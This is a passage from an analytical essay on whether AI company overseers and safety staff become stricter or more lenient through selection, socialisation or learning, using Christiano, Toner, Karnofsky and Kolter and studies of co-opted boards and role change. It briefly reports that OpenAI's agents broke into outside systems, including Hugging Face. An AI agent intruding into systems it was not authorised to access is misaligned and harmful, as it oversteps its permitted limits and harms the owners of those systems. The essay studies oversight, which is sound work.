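If selection explains Christiano's views, he should already have been worried when OpenAI chose him, and he was. In *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, the OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. It also had a reason to want a well-known critic then. As Raj notes, the appointment came after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had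 broken into outside computer systems. Selection helps to explain why an alarmed person sits on the SSC, but not why he sounded more alarmed in November than in September, unless OpenAI happened to choose someone whose views were already moving that way.

If socialisation were making Christiano more lenient, he would probably have given lower estimates, praised the company's safeguards or shown more patience with its plans. In public, he did the opposite during his first ten weeks. That rules out a quick, visible softening, but a slower one could still follow. His new colleagues could also have made him stricter. In his September statement, he said that a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about rapid self-improvement had resonated with him, and that other SSC members took the risks seriously.

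Learning best fits the timing of Christiano's change, because he named specific evidence, some of it only days old. Outsiders could read much of that evidence, so if learning is the whole explanation, similar people without a seat on the board should also have changed their views. Zvi read the same report on Anthropic's pace and thought it was what one should have expected, because it matched existing trends. He already expected fast progress, though, so his reaction doesn't show that Christiano was wrong to be surprised. A better comparison would be researchers who shared Christiano's September estimates and then saw the same evidence.

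Christiano may have chosen his words strategically in both statements. Readers of the September statement disagreed about whether being a director had softened its tone. One commenter on his post assumed it had. Another agreed that a directorship can have this effect but found the post stark compared with his earlier writing. If he held back in September and spoke more freely as a private citizen in November, his private estimate rose by less than his public one.

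He also had a reason to be forceful in November. Constantin reports that he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Public alarm might help bring that about, although there is no sign that he exaggerated.

The November interview also partly tests what Christiano's critics predicted. One of them, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, commented below Christiano's post that by joining the company he had in effect committed himself not to discuss AI developers honestly. Two months later, Christiano said publicly that intruders had got into OpenAI's systems and that developers should stop work central to their business. This counts against the strongest version of the prediction. He did not say where his fellow directors stood, so the critic may still be right that he won't speak honestly about disagreements on the board.

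### Advising the government and sitting on the board

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser to CAISI while he serves on OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal would prevent him from helping the government judge a model he will also vote on at OpenAI, or a competitor's model. The government would also lose an expert in the work he used to do for it.

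The series has no estimate from Christiano between 2023 and September 2026, a period that includes his two years in government as head of safety at CAISI. One commenter below Christiano's post had the impression that he largely stopped writing on the main AI safety forum around the time he joined the government. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures in Christiano and Wiblin, says that Christiano had published little in recent years.

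Much of the rise in his near-term estimate probably happened during that gap. Testing models for the government may have made him more worried, or he may have reacted to the same public progress as everyone else. A few confidential answers from 2024 and 2025 would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Helen Toner

Toner was an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023 and now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her strictest known decision as an overseer was to join the directors who removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

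On 29 September 2026, an NPR presenter asked her how worried she was on a scale from 1 (not worried at all) to 10 (the world is about to end). She answered "around a 4", according to WBOI's transcript. She was referring to the AI systems of that time, and said the challenge was how fast the number should rise as companies built more capable ones.

Her 4 can't be compared with Christiano's percentages. The scale measures worry, so a 4 does not mean a 40% chance of disaster. She was also talking about existing systems, while he was talking about what companies might build within the next year, and they could agree completely about both.

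Her earlier statements don't provide a baseline for that answer. While she was a director, she co-wrote an academic paper that mildly criticised OpenAI, and by one critic's account she apologised to the company for it. Neither shows how dangerous she thought AI was, though the paper alone would make her look strict and the apology lenient. Al-Sibai reports in *Former OpenAI Director Warns There Are Bad Things AI Can Do* that, after leaving the board, she told an Axios event that AI could cause serious harm in ways other than extinction. That doesn't show she had become less worried about extinction, since she may only have been naming additional dangers.

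The policy she favoured in 2026 is much clearer. She told NPR that frontier companies should have to disclose more and admit independent auditors, and that the government should at least certify those auditors. She said the rules should fall most heavily on the biggest developers so that others could catch up. She also thought OpenAI was right to delay its model. We would need an equally detailed answer from before she joined the board to tell whether she had changed her mind.

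If selection explains Helen Toner's views on safety, she joined OpenAI's board with settled concerns about AI. That is consistent with her previous job at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on AI risk. If the company had a lasting influence on her views, we would expect her to be loyal to its management, which is hard to reconcile with her decision to remove Sam Altman. If she learned from experience, events on the board made her less willing to take a developer's word. She has since said that the directors found out about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and her support for auditors would be a natural response. But she may have favoured outside checks all along.

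In the NPR interview, one of her answers may have been meant to avoid criticising her old company. When the presenter asked how seriously OpenAI had taken safety, she replied that this was a question about the whole industry. But she has openly criticised Altman on other occasions, so she probably meant what she said about competition between developers.

### Holden Karnofsky and the pause pledge

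Karnofsky's change of role is the most striking of the four. He led Open Philanthropy and held a seat on OpenAI's board in connection with a grant to the company. A commenter in *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* was not surprised that he held the seat for only three years, because the grant was for three years. Toner, his former colleague, then took his place. Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

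In February 2026, while Karnofsky worked there, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is evidence that the company's policy became more lenient on that point, but much weaker evidence that Karnofsky's views changed. A company can change its policy without anyone changing their mind, for example when its competitors get closer or different people make the decision.

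Karnofsky's own account of the decision can't settle the matter either. If he defends the change on the usual grounds, that fixed rules age badly, he may have thought so before he joined Anthropic, and perhaps joined partly for that reason (selection). He may have come to think so at Anthropic, when he would not have been persuaded elsewhere (socialisation). Or he may be defending in public a decision he had argued against in private (strategic expression).

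If learning explains the change, people outside Anthropic who had supported such pledges should have lost faith in them at about the same time. One comparison is Christiano, who promoted responsible scaling policies in 2023. By November 2026 he wanted developers to stop some of their work at once, which sounds like the opposite of Anthropic's change. But the pause he thought reasonably likely was one that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on. Someone can believe that a company gains little by stopping alone and still want all companies to stop together, so the two men may disagree less than it seems.

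In Karnofsky's case, the evidence doesn't rule out any of the four explanations. What he wrote about pauses before joining Anthropic would be the most useful to examine, because it could show whether he already held the view he now has a professional reason to defend.

### Zico Kolter

Kolter has said much less than Christiano about how dangerous he thinks AI is. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it published remarks by Christiano and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, but none by Kolter, whose committee Christiano was joining.

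Christiano's position is unusual in a way that could protect him from socialisation. According to a comment below his post, nine people sat on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI's commercial arm. Kolter was the only Foundation director who attended the commercial board as an observer, until Christiano became the second. As an observer, Christiano has no vote on ordinary business decisions and less reason to see himself as responsible for the company's growth. He could still come to like and trust the people who run it.

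All four explanations are compatible with his silence. OpenAI may have selected him because it wanted a discreet chair. Years of working with the company may have reassured him, or he may have seen alarming evidence that he is not free to discuss. He may also keep quiet so that executives will continue to speak openly to him.

OpenAI's release decisions don't show whether the committee's chair has become stricter or more lenient. The committee can require extra safeguards before a release, and outsiders may never hear about them. A chair who had become stricter could have demanded more safeguards without stopping any model.

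### Contracts that limit what people say

Some former insiders have also promised not to criticise the company they left. OpenAI's exit agreement required departing employees not to make disparaging statements to outsiders that might harm its reputation, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Christiano publicly confirmed for the first time, in the comments on his September post, that he had signed the standard agreement. He added that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none.

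The agreement affects the baseline for his series. It probably had little influence on his 2023 forecasts, which concerned AI in general, but it could have had more influence on what he said about OpenAI itself. Fortune reports that he explained his 2021 departure by saying he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, for which OpenAI "isn't the best". He may have had other reasons that he didn't feel free to share.

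OpenAI later told former employees that it would not enforce these terms, according to a CNBC report that *OpenAI Fallout* quotes. A researcher who compared statements from before and after might find that former employees had become much more critical, but some of them may have held the same views all along and only then felt safe to share them.

Outsiders also cannot easily work out whom the agreements covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* looked for people who had publicly said they were free of the terms and found seven, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who received the agreement but did not sign it. The post also speculated that Toner and Karnofsky might be under similar terms, assuming OpenAI had expected departing directors to sign. Toner's later criticism of Altman suggests that any such agreement did not restrain her much.

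### Why these four people are not typical

People who leave a series of dated risk estimates mostly come from the AI safety community, where publishing them is normal. Many overseers have other backgrounds. Anthropic's trustees have included a former central banker and an astrophysicist, who are unlikely to have published estimates of takeover risk before being asked to oversee an AI company. Christiano did leave a dated statement as an LTBT trustee, telling Patel in a 2023 interview that he would be unhappy if Anthropic decided by itself to hand the future over to AI. But he had been thinking about such questions for years, and his views may not be a good guide to those of his successors.

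A company may also appoint someone because of their public record. OpenAI's Foundation cited Christiano's independence when it chose him, so the sample includes people a company selected because they were known for strong views. Someone with that reputation has more to lose by softening their views in public than an unknown official does.

Government testers and internal policy staff are almost absent from the public record. Much of what they know is confidential, and their employers often speak for them. Christiano published little while he was in government, although he had written a great deal before.

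The four careers also overlap. All four people have served on OpenAI's board, and Toner and Karnofsky had both worked for Open Philanthropy before Toner succeeded Karnofsky on the board. If either organization shaped one person's views, it may have shaped others' too.

News coverage probably tilts the record towards alarm. Christiano's warnings in November produced headlines about death and enslavement. If another director had lowered her risk estimate from 4% to 3% after a reassuring year on a safety committee, she would have had less reason to give a lecture about it, and journalists less reason to report it. Public statements are therefore more likely to reveal overseers who become stricter than those who slowly become more lenient.

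## How much is decided by who is chosen, who leaves and who is removed?

Paul Christiano was already worried about AI when he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so his appointment gave the committee a strict member. Selection can also make a group of overseers more lenient, through who is invited, who leaves or who is dismissed.

The best evidence on who is invited to oversee a company comes from research on ordinary corporations. Many of the people who have left AI companies are known by name, but there are hardly any counts of similar people who stayed.

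### Who receives an invitation

Chief executives have considerable influence over who joins the boards that supervise them. At the least, they approve the list of candidates, and shareholders nearly always vote for it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, examined whether directors who join after a chief executive takes office supervise him less strictly. They call these directors "co-opted" and measure co-option as their share of the board, so a board with six co-opted directors out of ten has a co-option of 0.6.

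Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined under the current chief executive. It averaged 0.47 from 1996 to 2010 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies.

Coles and colleagues also tested whether boards removed chief executives who did badly. Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after a year of poor share returns. That link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was 0.32 (one standard deviation) above average, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. Companies often describe firings as voluntary departures, so the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. They therefore probably counted some real resignations as firings.

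The same rise in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. It was also associated with 3% more capital spending, but that result disappeared in tests that controlled for a company's industry rather than for the individual company.

Formal independence made little difference. On average, 69% of directors were independent, meaning that they neither worked for the company nor had close ties to it. But independent directors were associated with stricter supervision only if they had joined before the current chief executive, and those who joined under him were associated with weak supervision too. Barring overseers from owning shares may therefore do less than it seems to if management still picks the overseers.

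These results fit selection well. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes an argument that co-opted directors often come from the chief executive's network and share his beliefs. If so, those directors would have been sympathetic to him before their first meeting.

However, the results don't rule out loyalty that forms later. A director may feel grateful for her seat, or find it harder to challenge someone after working with him for five years. Coles and colleagues built another version of their measure that gives more weight to co-opted directors who have served longer, in case loyalty grows with time. It gave similar results, but the two versions had a correlation of 0.93, so comparing them can hardly show whether a board was sympathetic from the start or became so. The researchers also measured only what boards did and didn't ask directors what they believed.

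Another worry is that co-option might not be the cause, since a powerful chief executive might obtain both higher pay and more new directors. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a change in the rules of the two main American stock exchanges, which in 2002 began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason outside the company. The link with pay remained strong. The link with dismissals remained but was statistically weaker, and the effect on spending was no longer distinguishable from zero. These results make it more likely that the make-up of a board affects what it does. They still don't separate selection from loyalty, because the new directors could have been sympathetic from the start or grateful afterwards.

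Weaker supervision can sometimes benefit a company. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that co-opted directors are associated with more innovation, apparently because chief executives take more chances when they won't lose their jobs over a failed project. Such risk-taking is more worrying when the project could harm people outside the company. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link co-option to takeover defences, which make it harder for outsiders to discipline managers whom the board has failed to restrain.

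### Applying the measure to AI companies

The measure works badly for individual AI overseers. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, when Sam Altman was already chief executive, so she would count as co-opted, yet she voted to remove him. Christiano would also count as co-opted, yet Mint quotes him as writing when he joined that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

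The co-option measure works no better at Anthropic. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a founder, nearly every director would count as co-opted, even though the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven. Co-option is a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over appointments, and at a company with unusual rules it is better to look at that influence directly. If Anthropic's trustees still choose their own successors, selection will probably keep the trust close to its present outlook, whether that is strict or lenient.

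Companies also choose their outside evaluators, but the early evidence doesn't fit very well with the fear that they will admit only those who have been lenient with them. In August 2026, the nonprofit METR published a report on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The report helped to set off a national panic about AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic nevertheless agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems.

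Developers can also limit what evaluators see. Anthropic told its employees not to share model architectures with METR. OpenAI allowed METR only a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some findings from a later pilot. An evaluator whose standards haven't changed may therefore reach a lenient conclusion because she hasn't seen the worst material.

If AI companies resemble the ones Coles and colleagues studied, overseers will usually become more lenient on average when management chooses the new members. After a scandal, a company has more reason to appoint a known critic, so overseers may become stricter on average for a while.

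### Who accepts

Nobody publishes a list of people who turned down a seat on an AI safety committee. If the people who decline are more worried than those who accept, their refusals make the committee more lenient. But of two equally worried people, one may refuse because she thinks the company won't listen, while the other accepts because she thinks she can change it. So whether people accept may depend more on their confidence in the company, or in their own influence, than on whether they think AI is safe.

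A company's reputation affects who wants to work there. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety work, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both led safety work at OpenAI, made the same move in 2024.

When someone moves between companies, the average strictness at both can fall, even if nobody changes their mind or leaves the industry. Suppose four people at one company have strictness scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7. If the person with a score of 7 leaves for a company where three people all score 8, the average falls from 6 to about 5.7 at her old company and from 8 to 7.75 at her new one.

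### The board that lost to Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman but failed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, left the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

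This is the clearest case of an AI company's board losing people who had tried to restrain its management. Their departure probably made the board more lenient towards Altman. Whether it made the board more lenient about AI risk is less certain, because the directors' reported complaint was that Altman had misled them, which they could believe without thinking his models were dangerous. The overall effect also depends on the views of their replacements.

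The vote may also have made later directors more cautious, because they knew that the previous board had used its strongest power and failed. A new director as strict as Toner might reasonably hesitate to try again, and her hesitation would look like a difference in outlook.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's safety staff left in the months that followed. By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. They included Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much more capable than humans. OpenAI then closed the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

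Eight departures could be a large or a small number, depending on how many such people worked there. There are two counts with a denominator:

- Ten people, leaving out administrative and communications staff, contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for Superalignment research. Transformer found that only three were still at OpenAI in May 2024.
- About 30 people had worked on the safety of very advanced AI, by Kokotajlo's estimate later that year, and about 16 of them remained. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports his figures.

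The group of ten shrank further. The Decoder lists Collin Burns, one of the remaining three, among those who had left by the time of Kokotajlo's estimate. In July, OpenAI moved another of the three, Aleksander Mądry, from safety to research on AI reasoning.

By Kokotajlo's estimate, about 14 of 30 people left, or 47%. Kokotajlo is a critic who had himself resigned, and he counted people by the work they did rather than by what they believed. By the same arithmetic as for Judith's committee, the group's average would have fallen by 0.47 points for each point by which the leavers were stricter than the stayers. If the leavers were two points stricter, the average would have fallen by almost a whole point before anyone new arrived, but it wouldn't have fallen at all if they were no stricter.

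The stated reasons make the latter unlikely. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", and several of them criticised the company as they left. But he didn't give a reason for each person, and some may simply have had better offers. It would also help to know what share of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same period. If it was also close to half, the losses would be weaker evidence about safety.

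Transformer reported that four of the people who left, including Kokotajlo and Leike, appeared not to have signed the staff letter supporting Altman. This doesn't show that people who refused to sign were more likely to leave, because Transformer checked only people who had left. Testing that would require checking how many of all the people who hadn't signed were still there.

### Coxon's resignation

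Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He trained models and had no oversight role, so his resignation didn't directly change the membership of any group of overseers. It is still useful evidence because he explained his reasons in unusual detail.

He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead the company to do later. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down together.

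Coxon called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times, and he resigned days later. He seems to have changed his mind because of new evidence and then quickly left, so a survey of Anthropic's remaining staff would have missed the change.

Money can delay resignations. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares by then. Someone who becomes alarmed may wait months to resign, and until then she will count among those who stayed. Coxon's decision cost him his Anthropic shares, which makes his stated reasons more credible, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

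Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. He also said the company was trying as hard as it could.

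Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, though both thought the danger was serious. They may have disagreed about whether working at Anthropic made things better. If most leavers and stayers differ in this way, resignations will barely change the staff's average estimate of the danger, but they will increase the share of staff who think the right response is to keep building, carefully, at their own company.

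### Reassignment and dismissal

A company can also move a safety official to another job, and counts of departures don't include such moves. Mądry led Preparedness, OpenAI's catastrophic risk team, until the company reassigned him. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the post by spring 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Candela presented the move as his own choice. Neither case shows which way the team's average view moved, because the article doesn't give the two men's positions on safety.

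OpenAI said it had put safety governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Short terms give colleagues less time to influence a leader, but they also give the company a chance every year to choose someone more agreeable.

The most disputed removals came around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had recently expressed alarm in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) collects their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Wang warned about speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so.

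OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was.

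The researchers call OpenAI's reasons for firing them a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says managers told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

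Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the design of its Astra model, and that its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face report. He denies it. Balesni and Korbak had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Wang says that OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

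The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Some facts favour OpenAI. Many of its employees had criticised the pace of AI development and kept their jobs, and the three wrote that the company had encouraged open disagreement until that week, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. But OpenAI has given no specific public account of what they did wrong. Investigators also questioned other employees, so it might settle the matter to compare how OpenAI treated people with similar breaches but calmer views.

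The loss of three outspoken people makes the safety staff more lenient on average, almost regardless of why they left, unless their replacements are equally strict. Even a rule that OpenAI applied fairly could have this effect, because people who are very worried about AI have more reason to talk to outside safety groups and so run a greater risk of breaking a rule about what they may share.

The reason matters for what the remaining staff will say. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If so, OpenAI's employees may sound less worried after October 2026 without being less worried, which would be strategic expression. The company's directors could also be affected. Balesni says he had discussed with a board member a proposal to keep AI reasoning visible to humans. An SSC member who hears less from people like him may become more lenient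 because less bad news reaches her.

### The worried people who stay

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, shows that a great many worried employees remained at AI companies despite the resignations and dismissals. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance too fast for people to understand or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace.

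Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen companies had signed within days. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Wang later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was about 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The true share could be quite different, because it depends on how many Google and Meta employees are counted as working on advanced AI.

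Signing the letter is also only weak evidence that an employee has strict views on safety. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) points out that the letter asks for preparations to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Anthropic endorsed it, so an Anthropic employee risked little by signing. An employee who wanted an immediate halt might have found it too mild to sign, while one who was fairly relaxed could have signed as a precaution. So even if Wang's guess about the workforce is right, the 8–10% is not an estimate of how many employees are worried.

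Selection can transform a company's safety team or board while opinion among AI employees as a whole barely changes, because these groups are small. Three dismissals are few compared with more than a thousand signatures, but they would remove a tenth of a team of 30. On a committee of four or five, a single resignation can change the majority.

The letter could also help measure future attrition, because it lists people by name and employer at a known date. Each year, a researcher could compare how many signers still work for the same company with how many of their teammates who did not sign still do. Wang would already count as a departure.

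## Does taking up a new role change a person's attitudes?

Holding an oversight role might itself change a person's views, which would explain changes that appointments and departures can't. But few researchers have surveyed people before they took up a new role. The best-known study to do so is Seymour Lieberman's *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956), a survey of factory workers that began before any of them had been promoted.

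### Lieberman's foremen and stewards

The factory made home appliances in the American Midwest, and its workers had a union. In autumn 1951, Lieberman surveyed more than 2,000 of them about the company, its managers and the union. By the end of 1952, 23 of these workers had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards, who represent workers in disputes with management. He then surveyed both groups again and compared them with workers who had stayed in ordinary jobs and had similar backgrounds, motivation and earlier attitudes.

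The new foremen had become more favourable to management and more critical of the union. About half had a higher opinion than before of how much senior managers cared about workers, compared with about one in seven of the matched workers. The stewards had become more favourable to the union, but their views of management had changed little compared with those of the workers matched with them.

Lieberman thought foremen's attitudes changed more than stewards' because foremen did their new job full-time and could expect to keep it. Stewards still worked on the shop floor, spent a few hours a week on union business and might lose the post at the next election.

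A recession then led the company to cut production, which allowed Lieberman to run an unplanned second test. By 1954, eight of the 23 foremen were ordinary workers again and twelve were still foremen. Fourteen stewards had also given up the role, and six still held it. Lieberman surveyed these 40 people a third time.

After the eight former foremen returned to the shop floor, most of their attitudes moved back. The number who thought the union should not have more say in setting output standards went from one in 1951 to five while they were foremen, then back to one after their return. Output standards are the amount of work expected for a given wage. Among the twelve who remained foremen, the number holding this view rose from four to all twelve and stayed there. Two of the eight said the company was a good place to work in 1951, six said so as foremen, and four said so after their return.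 The stewards' attitudes reversed less clearly, partly because they had changed less in the first place.

### What selection can and can't explain

If management had promoted workers who already agreed with it, those workers would have given favourable answers in 1951 and changed little afterwards. The matched workers are also evidence against this explanation, because they started with similar attitudes and changed less. Management could still have picked men whose views were already becoming more favourable to it, or men who had begun to think like foremen because they hoped for promotion. The first survey was up to about a year before the promotions, which may not be early enough to rule out either possibility.

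The reversal is harder to explain by selection. Management would have had to promote men who were about to become more favorable to it, then demote those who were about to become less so. Managers may have done something like the latter, since they presumably chose which foremen to demote when the recession forced cuts. The eight who were demoted had been less favorable to management even as foremen, when only five of them opposed giving the union more say, compared with all twelve of those who kept the job.

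Demotion may also have made the men resentful, giving them a reason to think less of the company. Resentment explains their answers about the company more easily than their answers about output standards, although men who were angry with their managers might also have wanted a stronger union.

The numbers are also very small. The fall from five to one on the question about output standards is a net change of four people. If only those four changed their answers, they would all move the same way by chance one time in eight, as with Anthropic's four trustees. Similar movements on several questions make chance a less likely explanation, but the same eight people answered all of them, so the questions aren't independent tests. Fifteen of the 35 stewards and three of the 23 foremen were missing from the third survey, and they may have differed from the rest.

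The study is still better evidence that a role can change people than anything in the public record of AI overseers. It also suggests that the direction of the change depends on which side the role puts them on. Foremen and stewards came from the same shop floor and heard much of the same news, but they came to favour different organisations.

Some AI overseers are clearly on one side. A government tester works for a body whose purpose is to find dangers, while a member of a company's policy staff reports to the company's managers. A director on a safety committee is harder to place, because she sits on the board of the organisation she is supposed to restrain.

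### Worker directors at British Steel

British Steel's worker directors were in a similar position. In 1968, soon after the government nationalised the industry, the corporation began putting employees on the boards of its regional groups. It chose them itself, from names that came through the unions, and gave them some training. They kept their ordinary jobs and served part-time. At first they had to resign any union post, but the corporation later dropped this rule.

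The rule could have made the worker directors more independent of the unions, but it also cut one of their main ties to the workers they were supposed to represent. *Worker directors speak* (Bank and Jones, 1977) describes the conflict between the two parts of the role. Redundancies, which Brannen, Batstone and colleagues discuss in their book on the scheme, are an obvious source of this conflict. A worker director might hear the commercial case for closing a plant and then meet the people who would lose their jobs.

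Someone who feels this conflict has not fully adopted management's outlook, but she may have moved some way towards it. Measuring how far would require knowing her views before her appointment. *Employee Participation in the British Steel Corporation, 1970* (White, Brannen and colleagues, 1981) provides data from interviews with 5% of manual workers and 10% of foremen, clerical and technical staff at nine large plants. These data could help measure how far a worker director's views differed from the workforce's in 1970. But the first directors had by then served for about two years, and any gap might have existed before they were appointed, especially as the corporation had chosen them. The same problem arises with co-opted directors.

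### Officials at the European Commission

In Lieberman's factory, the role seems to have changed people's attitudes within about a year. One might expect a much larger organisation with a strong sense of mission to change them at least as much over a whole career. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, Hooghe (2005) tested this on senior officials of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws.

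The European Commission requires its officials to put the Union's interests first and take no instructions from national governments. It also recruits its own staff with little national interference. Hooghe therefore considered it a crucial case, reasoning that if the Commission couldn't shape its employees' views, other international organisations probably couldn't either.

She surveyed its top permanent officials twice. Between 1995 and 1997, she interviewed officials for an average of 80 minutes and then gave them a questionnaire, which 105 of the 204 officials in senior posts completed. In 2001 and 2002, she mailed a questionnaire to 230 officials, and 93 answered.

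At first sight, Hooghe's results look like strong evidence that working at the Commission changes people's attitudes. Hooghe compared officials with the public and with national elites, such as politicians, civil servants and business leaders, on whether the Union or national governments should decide policy in thirteen areas. Average support for the Union deciding was 65% among the officials, 56% among the elites and 53% among the public. More than 40% of the public described themselves by their nationality alone, but none of the officials did.

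If the job had produced this difference, officials who had served longer at the Commission should have favoured European authority more strongly. Hooghe scored each official from 1 to 7 on two questions, which asked whether member states should be the Union's central pillars and whether the Commission should become its government. She then estimated how the score varied with length of service among officials who were alike in other ways, such as their politics and the size of their home country.

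Each extra year of service was associated with an increase of only 0.014 points. At that rate, she notes, a neutral official would need 71 years to become a mild supporter of supranational government. Coming from a federal country mattered far more. With everything else at its average, an official from one of the most federal countries in the sample would score about 5.7 and one from the least federal about 3.8. She attributes this to Germans and Belgians growing up with power divided between levels of government, which makes another level above the nation seem less strange to them than to people from Britain or France.

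### How much weight the Commission result can bear

The estimate for length of service has a margin of error as large as the estimate itself. By the usual calculation, twenty years at the Commission could be associated with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.8. The true effect could be zero or a modest change that built up over a career.

The evidence for the influences outside the Commission is uneven too. Hooghe calls federal background, party ideology and experience in a national civil service highly significant, but in her main results only federal background is significant at the usual 5% level. The other two meet a much looser threshold of 15%. She also inferred the effect of a federal upbringing from officials' nationality, so it could reflect other differences between, for example, Germans and the French. All the factors together account for less than a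 quarter of the variation in officials' views.

Comparing officials by length of service may also miss the effect of taking up the role. Lieberman's foremen changed within about a year of promotion. If Commission officials did the same, nearly everyone in the sample would already have changed, because they had served for almost 19 years on average. Comparing an official with ten years' service to one with thirty would then show very little. Hooghe checked whether newcomers changed faster, using cut-offs from two to seven years, and found no sign of it. Newcomers told her that they had spent their first months trying to understand how the Commission worked. But a change in those months would be hard to detect without a measurement from before they arrived.

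The two surveys of European Commission officials were not a panel study, so they can't show whether individual officials changed their views. More than half of the people interviewed in the first round had left the Commission by September 2001. If officials who lost faith in European integration were more likely to leave, the long-serving ones would look more committed even if nobody had changed. Older officials also belonged to a different generation. One Dutch official said that people his age had become deeply European because they never wanted another war, a conviction he had held since long before he joined the Commission.

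The same doubts apply to the clearest sign of socialisation in the data. Among the 78 officials who joined before they were 30, each additional year of service was associated with a score 0.077 points higher, more than five times the figure for the whole sample. At that rate, an official would take about 13 years to go from neutral to mild support. Hooghe argues that new experiences affect people most when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. But someone who joins at 27 and is running a department at 55 has also been promoted many times, and officials with little enthusiasm for the Commission's mission may have been promoted less often.

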